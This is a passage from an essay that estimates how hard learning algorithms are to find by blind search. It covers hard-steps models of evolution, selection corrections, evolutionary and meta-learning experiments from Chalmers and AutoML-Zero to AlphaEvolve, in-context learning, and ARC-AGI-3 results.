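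Hanson's own figure for seven steps was 21%. Shulman and Bostrom take this to suggest fewer than eight hard steps, but a result that happens one time in five rules out very little. By the usual 5% standard, up to 13 steps fit. The model clearly excludes a history with hundreds of hard steps, in which luck sped up every stage of evolution. Between a few lucky steps, ordinary selection must have been fast enough by itself.

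The best estimate of the number of hard steps is roughly the time used divided by the time left, so it has changed with forecasts of the Earth's future. Carter first supposed that about five billion years remained, which implied one or two hard steps. Later climate models put the remaining time at about one billion years, because as the Sun brightens, rocks absorb more carbon dioxide and eventually leave too little for plants. Carter then favoured six steps, or five if life began on Earth instead of Mars.

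The estimated number of hard steps has since fallen again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used newer evidence that this absorption depends less on temperature than earlier models had assumed. In their simulations, land plants survive for up to another 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. Dividing the 4.4 billion years already used by 1.86 billion gives about 2.4 hard steps. The chance of completing seven hard steps this early also falls, to about 8%.

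Fewer hard steps do not necessarily make intelligence more common because, as Graham and colleagues point out, a single step can be arbitrarily improbable. One step with a chance of 10^-100 makes intelligence far rarer than ten steps with a chance of one in a thousand each.

### Apes, neurons and learning

The model is more useful for short intervals. About six million years separate us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, a given interval is that short only about 0.5% of the time:

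1 − (1 − 0.006/5.6)^5 ≈ 0.005

There is only about a 3% chance that at least one of the six intervals is short enough to fit into the evolution of humans from apes. Two hard steps are therefore unlikely to have both occurred in that period.

One hard step could still fit, as Shulman and Bostrom note. Erdil was unsure, but leaned towards the view that the change from apes to humans was too quick to include any. Which view is right depends on when the last step became possible. If only an animal like the chimpanzee-human ancestor could take it, it took six million years or less, which is very unlikely for a hard step. But if many large-brained animals could have taken it at any time in the last few hundred million years, it is no surprise that one did so only recently.

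The same formula applies to the first learning algorithms. The first neurons probably appeared 600 to 700 million years ago, and comparisons of living animals suggest that associative learning existed by the Cambrian, about 540 million years ago. Learning therefore took at most 60 to 160 million years to evolve after neurons appeared, and perhaps no time at all if the earliest nerve nets could already learn. With five hard steps, a given interval is that short in 5% to 14% of cases. If learning was easy, we would expect a short interval. The timing thus favours easy learning over hard learning by a factor of roughly 7 to 20, whether or not neurons were a hard step.

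That is useful evidence, but "easy" only means that the expected wait was well below billions of years. A change that took 100 million years of evolution across all animals on Earth would qualify. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, animals perform about 3 × 10^40 FLOP in that time. A learning algorithm could therefore be easy in Carter's sense and still require far more computation than any programmer could perform to repeat the search.

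The timing also can't show whether Earth was lucky in which nervous system design evolved first, and this luck matters a great deal for learning. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that only a few designs can later scale up to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and prevents others from evolving. Most planets therefore get stuck with a design that can't scale, and the few lucky ones have the history we see on Earth. Their records show no long wait for a good design, because each planet gets only one attempt.

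In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. Suppose something wiped out all animals with neurons every 50 million years on average. Learning would have to evolve before the next catastrophe, so on planets where it did evolve, it would follow neurons within about 50 million years on average, however hard it was. A short interval would then not show that learning was easy to evolve. This probably isn't much of a problem for neurons, because even the worst mass extinctions since the Cambrian left many kinds of animals with nervous systems alive.

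### Correcting for planets that failed

If one planet in 10^20 succeeds, counting the failures raises evolution's computation from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP. Erdil pointed out that hard steps make this too pessimistic for anyone who can run one long search instead of many short ones. The chance of success grows as tⁿ, so doubling the time with ten hard steps makes success about a thousand times more likely. To raise a chance of 10^-20 to roughly even odds, one has to extend the search by a factor of about 10^(20/n):

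| Number of hard steps | Extra time needed (orders of magnitude) | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 5 | 4 | 10^45 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

Erdil's figures came from Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which estimates how far apart rapidly expanding civilizations start. In that model there are about ten hard steps, and a region that produces one such civilization contains some 10^20 planets. The correction is then only about a hundredfold. (A fuller calculation for ten equally hard steps gives about 200.)

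However, the factor 10^(20/n) is a best case, because it assumes that the steps are about equally hard. If one step has a chance of one in 100 during the Earth's lifetime and another has a chance of one in 10^18, together they have the same chance of 10^-20 as two equal steps. But the search has to run far longer, about 10^18 times the Earth's lifetime, because it cannot finish before the harder step does. We cannot tell from the dates on Earth whether the steps were equally hard, just as we cannot use the times of successful lock-pickers to distinguish the two hardest locks.

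The number of steps and the chance of an expanding civilization are also both uncertain. With the two or three steps that Graham and colleagues suggest, even the best case needs 7 to 10 extra orders of magnitude. According to *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively*, the chance of an expanding civilization is most likely far below 10^-20 per planetary system. If it is one in 10^1000, the pessimistic figure that Shulman and Bostrom consider, even ten equal steps would require 100 extra orders of magnitude.

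Many short searches are wasteful on separate planets because a first step completed on one planet doesn't spread to the others. In software, a programmer could copy the simulated world where the step occurred over all the failed ones and continue from there, provided that someone recognised the step as progress. The programmer can also skip steps. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, a search that starts with artificial neurons needs no correction for them. Human-level intelligence could still be a hard step that the programmer has to repeat. If it is the only one, n is 1, and running one search for longer is no better than running more searches.

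### The case that intelligence is rare

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose four candidate steps and estimated how long each would be expected to take. The four were the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

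They started with a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10^19 years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where every step succeeded in time. The results for a model with three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence) were:

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all three steps | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
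|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 84% | 30% |

The dates make short expected times very unlikely, since a step that normally takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But they barely distinguish long expected times from far longer ones. On a planet where every step succeeded, a step with an expected time of 10^12 years would typically have taken about as long as one with an expected time of 10^18 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of the prior, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that even a 10% probability that the chance of success exceeds one in ten requires assuming that no step has an expected time above about 40 billion years, a limit they consider unreasonably low.

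They defend very long times by arguing that some steps may need a rare combination of parts. A protein with 300 links has more than 10^285 possible shapes, so finding one particular shape by random search would take far longer than the age of the universe. This argument is reasonable for the origin of life, because before life existed there was no selection to favour partial success. It is much less convincing for learning, which evolved in animals that selection had already been improving for a long time.

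Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that a second independent origin would rule out extremely long expected times, as repeated origins do for multicellular life, which probably evolved more than 40 times. An earlier date for a single origin would do much less to rule them out. Even if someone found eukaryotes that lived three billion years ago, an expected time of over a trillion years would still be consistent with that date.

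Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would overturn the result, but they find its other consequences too strange to rely on it.

### The case that there were no hard steps

Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's assumption that nothing delayed evolution on Earth. For about the first half of the planet's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen reached nearly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. People need at least half of today's level to live permanently, and an open fire needs almost 90% of it. They argue that humans appeared late because the Earth became suitable for them late, and that earlier evolutionary steps also could not happen until conditions were suitable.

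Restarting the clock makes a large difference. If human life became possible 400 million years ago and a billion years remain, the time used divided by the time left is 0.4, and no hard step is necessary to explain our date. Few suitable planets would then fail, and evolution's computation would need little correction. (Erdil's small correction would lose its basis too. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the criticism by Mills and colleagues has already blunted the impact of the grabby aliens model.)

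Mills and colleagues also question whether the five most popular candidates for hard steps each happened only once: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Evidence of other origins may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of plants took in a bacterium that became the part of the cell where photosynthesis happens. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them.

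The first organism to take an evolutionary step may also stop others from taking it later. Early photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. A step can therefore look unique even if it was likely to happen.

The five candidates are fairly evenly spaced, with an average of 0.84 billion years between them. Mills and colleagues accept that this makes the hard-steps model more plausible, but the support is weaker than it seems. Random dates are evenly spaced only on average, and the chance that all four gaps between five hard steps are at least half a billion years is only about 11%. Some researchers had also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, so the list was partly selected to fit the model.

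Defenders of hard steps have answers to the oxygen argument. Carter pointed out that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may have resulted from a hard step, perhaps the evolution of sex. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which animals had to wait for oxygen, and intelligence had to wait for vertebrates on land. The probability of fast steps went up, but more than 60% of the weight was still on chances below one in 10^12. However, this version used the same broad prior, so its result is not independent support.

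Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. This leaves part of Carter's puzzle unsolved, because the geological changes would still have taken nearly as long as the Sun keeps Earth habitable. They suggest that oxygen might rise faster on other planets. But if it often does, most observers should live on those planets, and we would still have to explain why we live on a slow one. They also concede that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, there were hard steps in geology instead of biology. They say their alternative to the hard-steps model is testable but doesn't disprove it.

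Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues later argued, in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), that only two steps were especially hard, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, the code is useless without an interpreter, and the interpreter depends on the code. For instance, genes encode the machinery that reads them. The code and its interpreter therefore have to develop together, and they use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of paths allows that. Their argument is a conjecture about why the steps were hard, and does not estimate the probability of either. Neither simple learning nor the neuron is on this list, among Carter's six steps, or among the five that Mills and colleagues examine.

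### Possible tests

Astronomers may be able to test some of these ideas by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by living things should be rare on Earth-like planets. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's and hardly any should have one like today's. If Mills and colleagues are right, planets at every stage should be common, with oxygen on the older ones and signs of technology on some of the oldest.

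Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, are much less habitable than Earth. If intelligence requires several hard steps, the extra time would make it at least 10,000 times more likely to evolve there than around a star like the Sun. If those planets were as suitable for life as ours, nearly all observers should live on them, but we don't. Climate models could help to check how habitable they are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that research will not find an easy route to life or to eukaryotes.

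An oxygen-rich atmosphere would not show whether a planet's animals could learn. A radio signal from another civilization would be much better evidence of learning, since its senders would presumably have evolved from animals that learned. Such a signal would also make the longest waiting times in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model very hard to believe.

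## Attempts to evolve learning algorithms on computers

We know of learning evolving only on Earth, but programmers can search for learning algorithms on a computer and count how many candidates they test. As with the fruit fly experiments, the selection effect does not weaken the evidence from a success. The result still depends on what the programmers supplied at the start, which varies a great deal between experiments.

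### Chalmers and the delta rule

David Chalmers, the philosopher who later reduced the argument from evolution to two premises, had an early success. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), he started with simulated neural networks that could not learn and used a genetic algorithm to search for a rule that would let them learn.

Each network had a few inputs connected directly to one output. Four numbers were available at every connection: the activity of the input (a), the network's output (o), the correct output (t) and the connection's current strength (w). The rule for changing the strength had to be a weighted sum of these numbers and their six pairwise products:

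Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

A genome was a string of 35 bits that set the coefficients. The first five bits gave k₀, which could be zero or a positive or negative power of two between 1/256 and 64. Each of the other ten coefficients took three bits, one for its sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Here is an example:

11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

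This genome sets k₀ to 4, k₈ to −2, k₉ to 2 and everything else to zero, which gives:

Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

This is a version of the delta rule, which engineers had known since 1960. The rule strengthens the connections from active inputs when the output is too low and weakens them when the output is too high. Backpropagation extends the same idea to networks with several layers.

The genome did not specify the starting strengths of the connections. These were random in every network, so a genome could score well only if its rule improved the network during its lifetime. To test a genome, the program created a network for each of 20 tasks, such as detecting whether the fifth input was on. It went through the task's examples ten times while the rule adjusted the connections, then measured the remaining error. The genome's fitness was its average score across the tasks, where 50%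 meant no learning and 100% meant perfect learning. Each run had 40 genomes per generation for 1,000 generations, or at most 40,000 evaluations.

At the start, no genome could learn to any useful extent. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs scored 92% on average. The delta rule appeared in about one run in five, and close variants appeared in others. One variant, 8(a − 0.5)(t − o), scored 98.3%, about the same as a well-tuned delta rule.

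Random sampling would have done worse than selection, but not enormously worse. A random genome encodes a working delta rule only if eight coefficients are zero, the other two are equal and opposite, and k₀ has the right sign. About one genome in 1.5 million meets these conditions, so a sample of 40,000 would include a delta rule about 3% of the time. Selection raised this to about 20%. The search succeeded largely because Chalmers had chosen a short formula that could express the delta rule, which he admitted was not "entirely coincidental". He wrote that evolving backpropagation in the same way would require either a highly complex genetic code or a simple one "rigged in advance" to allow it.

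The experiment's more lasting result is that rules evolved on many tasks also worked on new ones. When fitness depended on a single task, the evolved rules scored about 90% on that task but only 53% on ten new ones. Chalmers compares such a rule to an inborn ability that unfolds as an animal grows, because it leads the network to one particular skill. With about ten tasks, the rules did nearly as well on new tasks as on those used for selection. With 20, they scored 92.3% on the tasks used for selection and 91.9% on new ones.

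This fits the biologists' finding that fixed behaviour is enough when the best choice never changes. The fruit fly experiments and Hinton and Nowlan's model of the Baldwin effect both started with learners, but Chalmers's work shows that selection can get from no learning to general learning if a good rule is close by and the tasks are varied. However, his networks received the correct answer after every attempt, which animals seldom do.

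### AutoML-Zero

Thirty years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) gave evolution much less help. It searched for whole learning algorithms, including the network itself. Each candidate was a program with three parts. Setup prepared the memory, Predict read an example and gave an answer, and Learn received the correct answer and could change the memory. The programs could use 65 basic operations, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a vector by a matrix. These were operations that students typically learn before calculus. They included no derivatives, so any use of gradients had to evolve.

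The main searches started with empty programs. In each cycle, the computer deleted the oldest program in the population, picked ten others at random, and copied the fittest of them. It usually mutated the copy by adding or removing an instruction, changing a detail of an instruction, or rewriting a whole part of the program at random. A program's fitness was its accuracy on new examples after it had processed the training examples. A typical task was to tell two kinds of small pictures apart.

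Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were. They restricted the programs to the necessary operations and the right length, and tested them on simple problems where the answer was a weighted sum of the inputs. About one random program in 10^7 beat a standard hand-designed learner, and evolution was about five times as efficient as random search. On slightly harder versions, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage was much larger.

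They then generated data with a small two-layer neural network, which made the correct answer a more complicated function of the inputs. Random search found no solution, but evolution found a two-layer network and code that trained it by backpropagation. As in Chalmers's experiment, this required a variety of tasks. When fitness depended on one task, the evolved program already contained the right weights, but with 100 tasks that each needed different weights, it had to learn them from the examples.

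The result was remarkable, but the researchers had again narrowed the search by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network and its training require, and by fixing the number of instructions in each part.

They removed these restrictions for the main experiments, which ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. Each core could process between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second, so one experiment would cover about 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 candidates, including many duplicates. In 13 of 20 experiments, the winning program did better on new tasks than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. After the researchers tuned its constants, the best program classified 84.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a tuned two-layer network. It used several techniques that people had already invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different stages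 of training.

Random search with 4 × 10^13 trials can be expected to find something that takes about 45 bits to specify. The best program had nearly 20 instructions after the researchers removed the useless ones, and at roughly 14 bits per instruction it takes about 250 bits to specify. Many other programs would have worked just as well, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between 45 and 250 bits. But the search records also show improvements building on earlier ones, as cumulative selection requires.

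Selection needed good engineering to get that far. In a smaller version of the search, Real and colleagues added four improvements one at a time. The table gives the share of runs that found an algorithm better than a plain neural network:

| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also exchanging programs between processes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
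| Also skipping programs that behave like earlier ones | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Also using a second collection of pictures | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Also stopping weak programs early | 0% | 10% | 53% |

Two of these improvements have no close counterpart in nature, where every animal is tested even if an identical one has already failed. They are examples of the savings Shulman and Bostrom expected from a designed search. The table also shows that a failure can be misleading, since someone who had tried only basic evolution, or only ten processes, might have concluded that evolution could not find a learning algorithm.

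AutoML-Zero is good evidence that selection can assemble a learning algorithm from parts that do not learn. If each core performed about 10^10 FLOP/s, one main experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, some 21 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. But AutoML-Zero supplied the division of each program into predicting and learning, the loop that ran Learn after each example, and the correct answers. The programs also had no loops of their own, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. A search this small is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to find a learner that can handle language or plan ahead.

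### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that searches like these will ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason roughly as broadly as people. Byrnes accepts that engineers may use automated searches to tune a learning algorithm, for example by choosing the number of layers, but doubts that they will get AGI from a search that does most of the design and produces a learner whose principles nobody understands.

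Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and an animal's lifetime of learning to a training run. On this view, human engineers already design learning algorithms in place of evolution, as they designed flying machines.

The main argument for this view is that learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search. It makes sense to let a computer search for a program that recognises pictures, because such a program is quick to run and far too complicated to write by hand. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few fairly simple principles, and testing one properly can take weeks on a supercomputer. If a human-level learner needed a month to show what it could do, ten years would allow only 120 rounds of testing, which is enough to adjust some settings but probably not to invent a new kind of learner.

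Byrnes adds that when a search rediscovers a known algorithm, its designers have usually made sure that the search space contained it. This fairly describes Chalmers's experiment and the search that found backpropagation. It fits the main AutoML-Zero experiments less well, because the researchers chose operations without regard to any particular algorithm, although they still supplied the overall structure.

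The same complaint applies to evolution, because the earlier evolution of cells had supplied much of what brains needed. If a search doesn't count when a person or an earlier process has provided a good starting point, then the evolution of brains doesn't count either. But this reply doesn't help a programmer, who still has to find a good starting point.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of slow tests by searching on small tasks and using the results on larger ones. The AutoML-Zero programs evolved on pictures reduced to at most 256 numbers, and the best one also worked on the originals, which had 3,072. But some evolved programs had a learning rate that was right only by coincidence on the small tasks, and the researchers had to correct the code by hand. Some abilities may also appear only in large systems after long training, and a search on small tasks could not select for those.

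Byrnes also expects a learner discovered inside a general-purpose network to run much more slowly than one that people wrote, because nobody could adapt it to the hardware. For example, a network might imitate the computer's memory through a long series of multiplications instead of using it directly. The slowdown could be small if engineers start with a network design that suits their chips, as they usually do.

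One part of the objection is now outdated. In 2021 Byrnes wrote that attempts to discover learning algorithms from scratch had "not led to state-of-the-art results". In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to improve an optimizer, the part of a training program that sets how far each weight moves. They started with AdamW, a standard optimizer designed by people, and ended with a simpler one they named Lion. Lion uses gradients only to set the direction in which each weight moves, and it moves all the weights by the same amount. It matched or beat AdamW on a range of large models and used less memory. As in the fruit fly experiments, selection improved a learner that already worked.

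I think Byrnes is largely right about how engineers prefer to work, but this undermines only Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms. Their argument from problem difficulty doesn't depend on anyone running an evolutionary search.

### Recent searches and how blind they are

Many recent searches use gradient descent instead of mutation. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in a system would reduce the error, then moves all the numbers in the better direction. Such a search still has no long-range foresight, but it isn't blind in the sense that evolution is.

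In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 largely answers that question. In their system, each agent is a neural network that plays a game by choosing actions, and it also makes predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's outputs and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

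The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Hundreds of agents then learn in parallel, each in its own environment. The program calculates how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The search used 57 Atari games, with about 600 million steps of play in each.

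The resulting rule matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several sets of games, including some that the search had not used. A second version, which the researchers developed with 103 environments, was stronger. More numerous and more varied environments generally gave better rules, which agrees with Chalmers's result from 35 years earlier. Some of the extra predictions had also acquired a meaning, such as anticipating large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be about its next action.

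This is much more than tuning a few settings, and the discovered rule is a network rather than an equation a person could have written down. But the method was far from blind, because the researchers supplied the reward signal, the agents' design and the use of gradient descent within each agent, and the outer search also used gradients. The result is therefore only weak evidence that mutation and selection could have found an equally good rule.

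Another approach keeps evolution's method of selection but replaces its mutations with changes written by a language model. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, stores a population of programs with their scores. It prompts a language model to modify some of the better programs, then runs the new versions and keeps those that score well. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve in 2026 to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker.

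One of its discoveries is a new form of regret minimization. In this established method, a player tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, which is called the action's regret, and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest regret. Earlier versions gave less weight to old regrets. The new one varies that weight according to how much the regrets have been fluctuating, and it outperformed the best existing methods.

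A language model's proposals are about as far from blind mutation as variation under selection can be. The model has learned from a huge number of programs and research papers, so most of its changes make sense. AlphaEvolve can therefore make progress with thousands of candidates, whereas each AutoML-Zero experiment went through something like 10^13. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the language model and the work of the people who wrote its training data. As evidence about evolution, AlphaEvolve mainly shows how much a search gains from better variation. Watson made the same point about development, although AlphaEvolve gets its useful variation from people's work.

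Researchers can't yet say in general how much worse blind search performs than guided search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that there had been "a severe lack of comparison" between methods, which include evolution and proposals from language models. Any comparison would hold only for the kinds of problem tested, because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

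### In-context learning

The searches described so far all rewarded candidates for learning well. In-context learning, by contrast, appeared in models that developers had trained for something else. It is learning that a trained model does from its current input, without any change to its weights. For example, if the input defines several invented words, a language model can often use them correctly in a new sentence. It can't do this when given a different input that lacks the definitions.

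GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. OpenAI had trained it by gradient descent to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. That training was the outer search, and the inner learning happens when the trained model processes a prompt.

It makes sense that training a model to predict text would favour learning. A story about an invented country keeps using the same names, so a model that picks them up from the first page predicts the second page better. The training objective rewarded learning indirectly, through better predictions. Natural selection also rewarded learning indirectly, since animals leave more offspring if they learn where to find food.

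In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic worked out part of the mechanism behind in-context learning. They described components that find an earlier appearance of the current word in the text and predict whatever came next there. These components form during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time.

Some models do much more than copy. Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small models from scratch on lists of numerical examples, each following a different random formula. Given a new list, a trained model could predict further values about as well as the standard statistical method for that kind of formula. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of a simplified transformer, the network design behind language models, can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. When they used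 gradient descent to train small models on such tasks, the models behaved almost exactly this way.

Variety also mattered in a 2023 study by Allan Raventós and colleagues. A model trained on too few formulas treated every new problem as one it had already seen, and it learned new formulas properly only when training covered more than about 10,000.

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the evolution anchor is roughly 3 × 10^17 times larger. GPT-3's developers relied on gradients, a human-designed network, and human text, so its training compute, like that of other training runs, is not a fair measure of what blind search needs. The experiments with random formulas at least needed no human text.

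In-context learning is therefore a second example, after biological evolution, of an outer search that produced learners while optimizing for something else. It suggests that learning algorithms are not especially rare or isolated among the functions that a large network can compute, at least for a search that can follow gradients. It does not show whether mutation and selection could reach them as easily.

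Byrnes calls GPT-3 a partial exception to the rule that people invent all learning algorithms, but doubts that learning from the text it is given is enough for AGI. A person who works something out can build on it for years, whereas GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 pieces of words at a time and retained nothing afterwards unless its developers trained it further. Later models can take in far more text, and many can write notes for themselves, so how much they can learn this way can now be tested.

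### Unfamiliar games

In 2020 Cotra remarked that models could not yet learn to play a new video game as people do. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes close to measuring this. It puts a system into interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as success. At launch, people could solve all the environments, and the leading models scored less than 1%.

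Scores rose quickly after that:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, or harness, is the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the setup. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to what training alone has produced. The higher figures are also relevant to whether engineers can build a machine that learns unfamiliar games, since engineers build the setup as well as the model.

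*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's observation that the model wrote compact descriptions of each environment, recording the state of the level and what the different controls did. Some of the inner learning is visible in these notes. The model could improve at the game without any change to its weights. ARC Prize also reported that it surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels.

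Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive but said the key question is how robust the ability is. His concern is reasonable because the test's designers made the games small enough to solve by careful exploration, and many real-world tasks are not. Even so, Cotra's remark no longer holds for games of this kind. Models other than OpenAI's also have this ability. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

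These results are mainly relevant to the claim about engineers, because the systems behind them depended heavily on human designers and gradient-based training. Nobody has come close to the same ability by starting with empty programs and using only blind mutation, so nobody has yet measured how much computation that would take.
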